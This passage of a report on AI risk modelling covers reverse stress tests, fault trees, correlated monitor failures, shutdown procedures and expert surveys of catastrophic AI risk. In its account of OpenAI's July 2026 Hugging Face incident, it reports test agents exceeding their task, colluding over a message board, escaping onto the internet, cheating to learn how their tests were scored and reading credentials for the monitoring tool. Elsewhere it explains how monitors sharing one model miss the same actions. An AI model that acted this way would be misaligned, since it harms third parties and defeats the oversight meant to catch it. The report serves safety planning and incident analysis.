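The figures below are invented to show how the total builds up:

| Event | Class | Events a year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks customer records | Observed | 2 | $25m | $50m |
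| A nerve agent attack on a subway | Imagined | 1 in 500 years | $50bn | $100m |
| An AI-run attack on a power grid | Imagined | 1 in 100 years | $20bn | $200m |
| Whatever nobody has thought of | Unknown | ? | ? | ? |

Someone who relies on history alone puts the expected loss at $50 million a year. After two rounds, the estimate is $350 million. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios but picks up half of the imagined risk from the news and colleagues would estimate $200 million, $150 million too low.

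The average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. If the grid attack always cost $20 billion, the standard deviation of its yearly loss would be √(1/100 × 20²) = $2 billion, ten times its expected loss. An analyst who leaves the attack out also misses this variation, which matters more than the average to anyone who has to keep money in reserve.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that people who don't speculate underestimate the risk, but they measure the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate, so the result follows almost directly from leaving events out of a sum. To show that the larger total is closer to the truth, they need the underwriters to be right on average, which they assume for the size of losses by treating mistakes as random errors that cancel out. If most underwriters overestimate the losses from nerve agents, more rounds will make the total more precise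 but not more accurate, and there will be no claims to correct it because the events haven't happened.

### Why the writers and underwriters stay apart

The separation is meant to keep the story from biasing the estimate. A writer who has spent a month describing a catastrophe may come to believe in it, and may keep making it worse to hold readers' attention.

Suppose the first draft of a scenario describes a $10 billion disaster that would happen once in 1,000 years, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. The next draft raises the damage to $1 trillion. If nobody reconsiders the frequency, the expected loss rises to $1 billion a year, which might be enough for a regulator to ban the technology. An underwriter who sees that the larger disaster requires several more things to go wrong might estimate that it would happen once in a million years, which makes the expected loss $1 million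 a year, less than in the first draft.

In the model, the exercise calms exaggerated fears only if underwriters become sceptical quickly enough as the stories get bigger. Carpenter and colleagues also examine the case where underwriters are as anxious as the writers. The exercise can then do harm, especially in the early rounds, when a single frightening story makes up much of the total.

Separation removes the writer's attachment to the story, but the story is still vivid, and vividness misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Underwriters are at least used to pricing events that frighten their customers. Carpenter and colleagues don't report a trial, so it is unknown whether that habit carries over to AI.

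They name several other limits. Real attacks tend to come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new technique, but in the model one attack doesn't make the next more likely. Scenario writers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble past ones, so the teams should be varied. People who write many scenarios may also become overconfident and forget how much remains unknown.

Criminals could learn from published scenarios. An AI system working against its developers could too, and it might then choose something nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this conflicts with their wish to let insurers, companies and governments share them.

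The rounds would continue only while another one is worth more than it costs. Early rounds should help most, because outsiders gradually learn about the same dangers anyway. A tenth version of the subway attack will probably be less informative than a first scenario about the power grid.

### From a scenario to an emergency plan

A scenario can help even if its estimated probability is badly wrong, as long as it includes a step at which somebody could have prevented the loss. Carpenter and colleagues ask scenario writers to include such a step. In the subway example, it comes when the terrorist asks the AI model for toxic molecules. If the developer watches for such requests and reports them, security agencies can check laboratories for missing materials and consider warning passengers.

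Emergency planners take the incident as given, as in a reverse stress test, and work out who would notice it, who would be told and what they could do in the time left. The pandemic exercise of 2019 shows why they have to do this early. In the subway scenario, the staff who see the request might have weeks to act, but the transport authority would have about two hours on the day, so a plan that begins with the authority misses most of the chances to intervene.

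An emergency plan limits the damage from an attack under way, while a reverse stress test might lead a developer to remove a dangerous ability from a model before release.

### Estimating each step

Stelling and colleagues also want developers to use scenarios to justify their thresholds. They think a developer should state the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. It should then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and use a model of how the harm would occur to show that the pair keeps the risk below the limit.

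SaferAI's method for joining scenarios to numbers breaks each scenario into steps, estimates them for a world without the AI model, and then has experts judge how much a model with a given test score would change them. An invented example shows the arithmetic for ransomware attacks on hospitals:

| | Without the model | With a model that scores 60% on a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 40 |
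| Share that succeed | 10% | 15% |
| Average damage | $5m | $5m |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **$10m** | **$30m** |

The model adds $20 million a year. If the developer has said it will accept an extra $5 million, its safeguards must meet a standard of preventing 75% of the increase. The score of 60% is the sign of danger.

This is more informative than a threshold alone, because a critic can dispute a particular number. Someone who thinks only 30 attempts would occur can enter that number and get a result of $22.5 million. The weak point is the link between the test score and the behaviour of criminals. There is little data on that link, so most of the precision comes from expert judgement.

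Analysts can use probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed largely for nuclear power stations, to trace such steps in either direction. They can start with a fault and follow what it might lead to, or start with an accident and work back to what must have failed and what must have caused each failure. Researchers who have adapted the method for AI work in both directions between features of the AI system and harm in society.

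Backward tracing is the engineering method most similar to a reverse stress test, and it reveals a common mistake in combining safeguards, which is to assume that they fail independently. Suppose a dangerous request gets through only if two monitors both miss it, and each misses 1% of such requests. If they fail independently, one request in 10,000 gets through. If both monitors run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same requests, and close to one in 100 could get through. A bank makes the same mistake when it treats the default risks of landlords who share a tenant as independent.

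### Which of these are reverse stress tests?

Nagaraj and Lee use the term "reverse stress testing" for AI agents. The other proposals use some of the same logic under different names. Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led" and the scenarios it produces "threat scenarios". The EU code's term is "systemic risk modelling", and engineers speak of backward tracing or fault trees.

Dark speculation combines ordinary and reverse stress testing. The writers need to find a route to a catastrophe, which resembles a reverse stress test. The underwriters then estimate the cost of a fixed event, as insurers do in an ordinary stress test. None of these methods, as described, requires the developer to assume that its safeguards were working but failed to prevent the harm.

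### What bank tests can teach AI regulators

Microsoft, which develops AI models, asked experts in eight areas how lessons from their fields could improve AI testing. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge, who wrote about banks, argues that regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the consequences. In 2009, the Treasury's rescue money gave them a way to contain the damage.

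No fund can make a dangerous model safe, so an AI regulator would need another way to contain the consequences. The nearest equivalent is a safe replacement that the model's customers could switch to. Without one, a regulator who found a serious fault in a model that hospitals were using would be tempted to keep quiet or pass the model anyway. This is a reason to test models before release, when nobody depends on them yet.

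Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity, as a field where tests may provide insight into risk more than trigger enforcement. That describes some bank tests but not the main US one, which normally sets each bank's capital buffer. Microsoft also has an interest in tests without penalties. Barr provides better support for the idea, since he wants to separate the US test from capital requirements so that supervisors can try more scenarios.

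According to Microsoft, the experts warned that early design choices are hard to undo. Credit ratings are an example. US regulators began relying on a few private agencies' ratings decades before 2008. By 2008, the banks that created mortgage-backed bonds were paying the agencies to rate them, and knew enough about the agencies' methods to design bonds that would get high ratings. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator, and knows the test in advance, could similarly design a model to score well. Regulators could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and changing the test questions.

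### No capital ratio for AI

The most serious objection to copying bank stress tests is that AI has no agreed equivalent of the capital ratio. A bank can add up all its losses in pounds, but AI developers have no common unit for measuring both a leak of model weights and a filter's failure to catch dangerous requests.

Suppose one developer's filters block 99% of requests for help with weapons, but its security is poor. Another blocks 95% and protects its model weights well. Which developer is safer depends on whether attackers would rather ask the model for help or steal it, and experts may disagree about that. A supervisor who combined the two measures into a single score would have to decide how much each should count, and developers would then improve whichever was easier to raise.

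Dark speculation produces an estimate of expected damage in dollars, which provides a common unit but no pass mark. Unlike a bank, which can raise capital to make its failure less likely, an AI developer doesn't make an attack less likely by raising money. The damage estimate is also only as reliable as the estimated frequencies used to calculate it.

The objection is strongest against a test that ranks developers or sets a requirement for each one, and much weaker against a reverse stress test, which needs a recognisable endpoint and a list of weaknesses to fix. If a developer discovers that it would take nine hours to withdraw a model when its scenario allows two, it knows it has a problem without calculating a ratio. But it can't tell from this how much safer it will be overall after fixing the problem, or how it compares with a rival.

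### Tests of how finance would withstand AI

Financial regulators and firms have begun a kind of AI stress test that is different from these proposals. The Bank of England is simulating how AI agents might trade in financial markets, according to QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks*. The Bank is worried about herding, in which many agents buy or sell at the same time. The danger is similar to that of many banks planning to sell assets in the same crisis, but agents built on the same model might all react to a single piece of news.

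Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that stress tests designed for AI could be "extremely valuable", according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. He suggested including AI in future tests of the whole financial system.

Firms are also testing what AI could do to their investments. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, has lent to and invested in software companies whose products AI might replace. Its chief risk officer said it would test parts of its portfolio against shocks worse than any in the historical data, according to QA Financial's *Macquarie steps up testing of software exposure as AI hits valuations*.

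These are ordinary financial stress tests with AI as the cause of the shock. They measure harm to banks and investors, so they report the result as a capital ratio, or at least as a monetary loss. A chemical attack that killed 200 people might barely affect that result. A fall in software shares could produce huge losses even if no AI system had malfunctioned. An AI developer could still use the results in one part of its own test, to help judge whether lenders and investors could keep funding it after a disaster that also hit the markets.

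## A worked reverse stress test for an AI developer

The example below applies a reverse stress test to an invented AI developer. It starts with the failure, works back to the causes, and then moves to decisions. The developer's figures are also invented, and the hazards are described only in general terms.

The developer earns $5 billion a month, mostly from companies that use its model as an agent. The model works on their computer systems for hours without a person checking each step. A filter examines every action before the model takes it and should block harmful ones. A monitor reads the record afterwards and alerts staff if something looks wrong.

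The staff take the property-damage threshold from California's SB 53 and write down their endpoint: "It is 1 December next year, and a single incident involving our model has caused more than $1 billion of damage."

### The fault tree

The failure goes at the top of a fault tree, and "gates" below it show how its causes combine. An AND gate means all the causes must happen, while an OR gate means any one is enough. For example, a driver is stranded if a tyre bursts AND the spare is flat. The spare may be flat because it has a leak OR because nobody inflated it.

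The developer's tree has an AND gate at the top with five conditions below it. Four of the conditions have two possible causes, joined by an OR gate:

| Condition (all five must hold) | Causes (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| The model has the capability | It can do the harmful task |
| Someone misuses it, or it acts without authorisation | A customer gives it a harmful task; or it goes beyond a harmless one |
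| Safeguards fail | The filter approves the action; or a software error lets the action bypass the filter |
| Nobody notices in time | The monitor misses the action; or its alert reaches nobody |
| The response fails | Nobody on duty may stop the model; or stopping it takes too long |

A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is just enough to produce the failure, so that removing any one of them would prevent it. Here each set contains one cause from every row, so there are 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets of five causes.

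The staff then notice that the filter and the monitor both run on the same small AI model, so both may miss the same harmful actions. This common fault satisfies two conditions at once and adds 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 cut sets, each needing only four causes instead of five separate ones.

The staff have learned this without estimating any probabilities. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation gave the Apollo programme an unacceptably low chance of success, which put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The handbook also warns that several likely and almost harmless events can combine into a disaster, and that such combinations are often more dangerous than a single rare event. The causes in the table could combine in this way, though a manager might dismiss any one of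 them.

Fault trees suit AI less well than they suit rockets. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the classical methods assume engineers can list most failures in advance, which they can't do for a general-purpose model. Each condition therefore also needs a branch for other causes.

### What a common fault does to the odds

Suppose the filter and the monitor each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 10% × 10% = 1% of the time.

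Now suppose the common fault has a probability of 5% and disables both. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, so its own separate faults must account for the rest. If q is the chance that one of them fails when the common fault is absent:

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q = 0.053

both fail = 0.05 + 0.95 × q² = 0.053

Both now fail 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as before, although neither has become less reliable. (The two answers match only because the common fault causes exactly half of each one's failures.)

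If the model attempted a catastrophic action four times a year and the response failed half the time, the developer would expect to reach its endpoint once in 50 years if failures were independent, and about once in ten years with the common fault. Even once in ten years may be optimistic, because attackers learn from their failed attempts, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. An attacker who discovers the common fault can use it every time, so the 5% no longer applies.

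The calculation also shows that money is better spent on removing the dependency than on reducing q. Halving q for both the filter and the monitor lowers the chance that both fail only from 5.3% to 5.1%. Removing the dependency lowers it to 1%, even if each still fails 10% of the time.

Real AI safeguards can come close to these invented figures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 agent actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Fixed rules were slightly worse than either judge alone, missing 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

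So adding a weaker check of a different kind can help more than adding a second good check of the same kind. However, Yang's actions did not come from an attacker trying to get past the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules missed more than half of the cases in one unfamiliar set.

Buying the second check from another company may not make it independent either. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write the same program separately and ran the 48 acceptable versions on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, but only about 115 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A filter and a monitor built from the same vague definition of "harmful"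 could have the same problem. The redundancy still helped. Groups of three programs that voted on each answer averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program.

### One route, hour by hour

The staff turn one of the sets of four causes into a sequence. They assume damage starts after two hours and grows by $100 million an hour.

| Hour | What happens | Damage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent goes beyond its task. The filter approves the action and the monitor ignores it | 0 |
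| 2 | Equipment at several companies begins to fail | 0 |
| 9 | One of the companies traces the problem to the agent and calls the developer | $0.7bn |
| 12 | Engineers are still looking for an executive who can approve a shutdown | $1.0bn |
| 15 | An executive approves it | $1.3bn |
| 17 | The cloud companies confirm that every copy of the model has stopped | $1.5bn |

The developer spent nine hours not knowing, six deciding and two carrying out the decision. The staff rerun the sequence with a separate monitor that raises an alert after one hour, and with a rule that cuts the decision to 30 minutes:

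| Change | Hours until the model stops | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $1.5bn |
| Faster decision | 11.5 | $0.95bn |
| Separate monitor | 9 | $0.7bn |
| Both | 3.5 | $0.15bn |

Either change keeps the damage below the threshold, but the faster decision leaves a margin of only half an hour, which a slightly slower phone call would use up.

The 30-minute limit comes from a real rule. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

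### Four decisions

The developer chooses four actions and checks whether each would be fast enough, whether it would survive commercial pressure and whether it depends on other firms.

| Action | Speed | Commercial pressure | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the monitor fixed rules and a different AI model | Takes three months, so it must come before an incident | Managers may later merge the two systems to save money | The different model may come from a rival |
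| Set a trigger that pauses any agent contacting a system outside its task | Minutes, if the pause is automatic | Customers will want a looser trigger after a few false alarms | Customers must say which systems belong to the task |
| Let the engineer on duty stop the model without approval | 30 minutes | The engineer may fear blame for lost revenue | None for the decision itself |
| Rehearse a full shutdown twice a year, once at a weekend | Shows whether two hours is realistic | Drills interrupt paying customers, so managers may postpone them | The cloud companies have to take part |

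Stopping the whole service costs the developer about $7 million an hour in revenue, while the damage in the scenario grows by $100 million an hour. If each alarm led to a one-hour pause and a real one prevented an hour of damage, the pauses would be worth their cost even if only one alarm in 14 were real. But the developer loses the $7 million while other people suffer most of the $100 million, so an executive with a revenue target is a poor choice to decide when to pause. The developer instead promises not to punish engineers for false alarms, and requires senior approval to restart the model rather than to stop it.

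Commercial pressure can also weaken several safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) lists unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety among the failures that different safety techniques can share. In the month before a big launch, the same managers might loosen the filter, delay the new monitor and cancel the drill. The staff add commercial pressure to the tree and give control of the drill dates to a board member who has no role in launches.

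Finally, they assume that all four actions work and look for another way to reach $1 billion of damage, as the FSA asked banks to do. They find that thieves can bypass the filter, the monitor and the shutdown procedure by copying the model's weights and running them on their own computers. The theft satisfies three conditions at once, so the cut set has only three causes: the capability, the theft and the misuse. The next dollar should probably go towards protecting the weights, because a third monitor wouldn't stop the thieves.

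### The July 2026 break-in as a check

Engineers also use fault trees after an accident, to answer the question "why has it gone wrong?" (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026, *Actual causality in fault trees*). The invented tree can be checked against a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

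| Condition | What happened | Was the cause in the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents found and used unknown flaws in other companies' software | Yes |
| Misuse or unauthorised action | The agents went far beyond their task, and no person told them to | Yes |
| Safeguards fail | OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, to measure what the models could do | No |
| Nobody notices in time | Staff saw warning signs in late May and on 27 June but did not act on them in time | No |
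| The response fails | OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests on 7 July; agents were back on the internet the next day | No |

All five conditions fit, but the tree was missing three of the actual causes. It assumed that the developer wanted its filter switched on, that an alert would work if it reached somebody, and that a stopped model would stay stopped. The staff can add all three causes. They should also test agents in groups, because METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Testing the agents one at a time would have understated their capabilities.

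A tree is easy to fit to an event that has already happened, and a box as broad as "safeguards fail" could cover almost any accident. A harder check is whether the tree would have changed a decision. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The invented developer's trigger would have paused the run that day, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But the approval for a restart matters as much as the power to stop, because the pause would have achieved little if the developer had restarted the run before understanding the cause, as OpenAI did in July.

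OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which did not run on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It used the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour, so the monitors may give less warning of a different incident.

The event also involved shared points of failure. One internal software service gave the agents both their message board and their route to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents later got into OpenAI's own systems and read stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This put the tool meant to detect escaped agents within their reach. OpenAI concluded that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

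The damage stayed far below $1 billion mainly because of the agents' goal, which METR thinks was mostly to learn how the test was scored. No safeguard had steered them towards this fairly harmless goal, so the invented developer shouldn't treat the small loss as evidence that its own controls would work.

### Judging someone else's test

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. A reviewer can ask whether the team did this, but can judge only from what they are allowed to see.

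METR's investigation had unusually good access. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, and OpenAI's response to the incident was out of scope. METR disclosed these limits, along with its worry that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. For future cases, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

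A reviewer with little time should first ask what the safeguards, the monitors and the response have in common. If a team misjudges this, its estimate can be wrong by a factor of five even when every other number is right.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Could two people disagree about whether the endpoint had happened? | "Severe harm", with no amount |
| Does the endpoint describe harm to other people? | Every route ends in lost revenue or bad publicity |
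| Do some routes assume that the safeguards were on, and others that staff had turned them off? | Only one kind appears |
| What do the safeguards, monitors and response share? | The team multiplied failure rates without listing shared models, software, suppliers and managers |
| Where did each probability come from? | A precise figure with no source or range |
| Did the team check the tree against a real incident? | Only the broadest boxes match |
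| Who can stop the model, and who can approve a restart? | The person responsible for the launch decides both |
| When was the last shutdown drill, and who took part? | It was on a weekday afternoon, without the cloud companies |
| Which route still leads to the endpoint after all the fixes? | The team says there isn't one |
| What has the developer changed because of the test? | Actions with no owner or deadline |
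| What could outside reviewers see, and who could edit their report? | The developer could remove passages without saying so |

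## Scenario methods compared with likelihood scoring for rare AI catastrophes

Scenario methods, which include stress tests and reverse stress tests, are generally better at finding risks and safeguards, while likelihood scoring is better at ranking risks. The hypothetical developer learned that its filter and monitor shared a weakness before it had estimated any probabilities. But it couldn't use its fault tree to decide how much to spend on that weakness and how much on other measures, such as screening customers. Deciding whether to release a model requires both scenario methods and likelihood scoring.

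| Task | What likelihood scoring needs | If that is missing | What scenario methods need | If that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unlisted risks | A list of risks to score | An unlisted risk gets no score | A failure endpoint and people who know the system | The team rewrites disasters it already knows |
| Ranking risks | Probabilities and a common scale of harm | The order reflects guesswork | The same two things, from some other source | The best story comes first |
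| Choosing safeguards | How much each safeguard would lower a score | Money goes to the highest score, even if nothing can lower it | The steps that lead to harm, and how long each takes | Safeguards block steps that attackers can skip |
| Deciding whether to deploy | The total risk and a limit to compare it with | A moderate score passes for approval | The same, plus a nearly complete set of scenarios | The developer treats the risks it found as all the risks |
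| Tracking change | New estimates made in the same way as the old ones | Scores stay the same while models improve | A record of the assumptions behind each step | Scenarios rely on safeguards that no longer exist |
| Resisting motivated judgment | Estimators with nothing to gain from a release | A rating of 2 becomes a 1, and nobody can prove it wrong | A fixed endpoint and outside reviewers | The team drops awkward scenarios as "implausible" |

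Neither method does well on the last task. A reviewer can more easily challenge a step in a scenario, such as an engineer reaching an executive on a Sunday night, than a rating given without explanation. But the reviewer can at least see a low rating, while there is no record of a scenario that the team chose not to write.

### The best case for likelihood scoring

The grid that gave the invented bank's property collapse a score of 5 is the weakest form of likelihood scoring. That result would have been fixed by adding one rule, that any risk rated catastrophic gets an owner and a budget, however unlikely it seems.

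Scoring can also cover far more threats than scenarios can. The UK government plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one risk matrix, as Touzet and colleagues point out, and writing a detailed scenario for each would take much longer. They favour going beyond scores to actual probabilities where possible. Probabilities let people compare AI with other industries, see which step of an attack AI makes easier, and correct an estimate when new data arrives. They also warn that people trust a number too much when it looks precise.

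A good scoring exercise would therefore do what a recent study did: ask many experts, let them express uncertainty, and report the chance of a catastrophe separately from the average harm.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

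For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take new AI-specific precautions, then assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

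These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Races between companies or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
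| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The risks' average severities are almost identical, but their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%, so ranking them by average severity would hide the difference that matters most for rare disasters.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The estimate for races between developers fell much further than the one for concentration of power, so the ranking depends on whether precautions are assumed. Either ranking is a weak guide to spending, because the experts weren't asked which precautions would work and may have imagined different ones.

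The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the panel's average, not how much individual experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that opinions differed most on the chance of a catastrophe, especially for risks with no precedent, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. Each expert could name three top concerns from the full list, but only 26.8% named the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

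The estimates may be too high. The panel members volunteered for a survey on AI risk, so they may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and they rated their own specialities. Experts in a field also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel's figures differed from those on forecasting platforms by up to a factor of ten, so a forecaster might say 2% where the panel said 20%.

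The 24 figures also can't be combined into a total risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but 10% if they all described the same event. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the figures. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the total risk and how much of it that model would add, which the study didn't try to estimate.

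### Is a 10% chance tolerable?

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. They cite US guidelines for dams but don't give the limit. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that such a risk would also be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's published limit is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). If 10,000 aircraft are in the air at all times and each such failure kills 300 people, the limit allows about one crash every 11 years, or an average of 26 deaths a year.

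A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe kills a million people, that is an average of 21,000 deaths a year, about 800 times the aviation limit. Even a tenth of the experts' estimate would be nearly 80 times the limit. But the comparison doesn't work for catastrophes that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, and the study doesn't separate these from the deadly ones.

### Why a budget needs probabilities

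Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards, each costing $50 million a year. Each would halve the chance of a different catastrophe that would cause $20 billion of damage. Scenarios have shown that both safeguards would work. If one catastrophe would happen on average once in 100 years and the other once in 10,000, the first safeguard would prevent average losses of $100 million a year and the second $1 million. A developer that refuses to estimate these probabilities still has to pick a safeguard, and its choice will imply a view about which catastrophe is more likely.

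The estimate can be rough. A safeguard breaks even when the loss it prevents equals its cost:

½ × yearly probability × $20 billion = $50 million

The break-even probability is 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. Experts who can't agree whether an attack would happen once in 20 years or once in 100 can still agree to buy the safeguard. If their estimates range from once in 100 years to once in 1,000, the decision depends on which estimate is right, so the developer knows to research how likely the attack is.

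### Acting before the probability is known

Some safeguards are so easy to put in place that developers don't need this calculation to justify them. The hypothetical developer let the engineer on duty stop the model, which sped up the response in every route to the incident where somebody had to make that decision. The change would have been worthwhile whether the incident was likely to happen once in ten years or once in 1,000 years.

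Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, make a similar point about risk models, which link what an AI system can do to the harm that might follow. Building a risk model is useful before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps an attack depends on. People who disagree about the numbers may still agree on what to do. For example, two models might estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks at $50 million and $2 billion, but both might show that better monitoring would help more than extra staff training.

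The cheap safeguards eventually run out, and the developer is back to choosing between expensive ones.

### Where scenario methods go wrong

A team can always write another scenario, and Jackson and colleagues found no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where experts have catalogued attacks in detail. They suggest that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a developer will accept a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. It should stop if its scenarios add up to 3%, but a total of 1% doesn't settle whether to go ahead, because the scenarios it hasn't written could add more than another 1%.

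One practical rule is to stop adding scenarios when several in a row have led to no new safeguard. This shows that the team has stopped learning, though perhaps because its members think alike.

Vivid stories also attract too much attention, as the experiments on detailed stories showed. One response is to use separate underwriters, as Dark Speculation does. Slow harms are neglected most because they make poor stories. Scoring has the same problem. Saeri and colleagues think their experts may have found it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change reaching the catastrophic level.

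Scenarios with different endpoints have no common scale, which is also why AI has no capital ratio. Likelihood scoring can put them on one scale, but only if somebody decides which harms belong at the same level. The Delphi study put permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million.

Finally, limiting the exercise to "plausible" scenarios still relies on an unstated probability. A team that rejects a scenario as implausible has given it a low likelihood score, as the invented bank did with its property collapse. Suppose one reviewer rejects anything less likely than once in 100 years and another rejects anything less likely than once in 10,000 years. Both will say they considered every plausible scenario, but only the second reviewer's report will include an attack expected once in 1,000 years.

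A team can screen out a serious risk by splitting it into separate scenarios. If an attack could happen in ten ways, each with a yearly chance of one in 1,000, a strict reviewer would reject all ten as too unlikely, although their combined yearly chance is about 1%. Teams should state their cut-off as a number and apply it to the combined chance of all routes to an outcome, not to each route.

### The demand for a total

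Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object to Meta's plausibility criterion because failing to find a route to a catastrophe doesn't show that none exists. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own.

A review of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025, found that none included a process for estimating probabilities. The companies listed dangers they could foresee and planned for those, which in effect treated everything else as negligible. Anthropic, for example, said it would make a compelling case that it hadn't overlooked any threat with a substantial risk, but the same document left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because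 the company didn't understand it well enough.

Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish its estimate of total risk, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, and how much remaining risk it will accept. The total should include a figure for unforeseen dangers, even if it is a guess, because a 20% chance of disaster warrants different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They suspect companies avoid such figures because honest ones would show that the companies should stop.

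The missing numbers don't prove that motive, since a company might also leave them out because it has so little data. A company determined to release a model could also publish an estimate of 0.2% and release it anyway, but critics could then ask where the estimate came from, which they can't do if there isn't one. Some of the criticism may be out of date, as Meta, at least, has since replaced its framework.

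### Limits on the probability of a scenario

Campos and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, propose setting a limit on risk before training begins. Ideally, regulators would set this limit, expressed as probability times severity. Where the harm is hard to measure, the limit would instead apply to the probability of a described scenario. Their example is a limit of 10% on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

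That example would allow a 41% chance over five years, so it is not cautious, but stating the number lets anyone see that.

As in the hospital ransomware example, the limit then sets the standard that the safeguards must meet. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist for the worst risks, so a developer will often have to restrict what the model can do. If the developer can't meet the standard, it must pause development.

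### Bayesian networks

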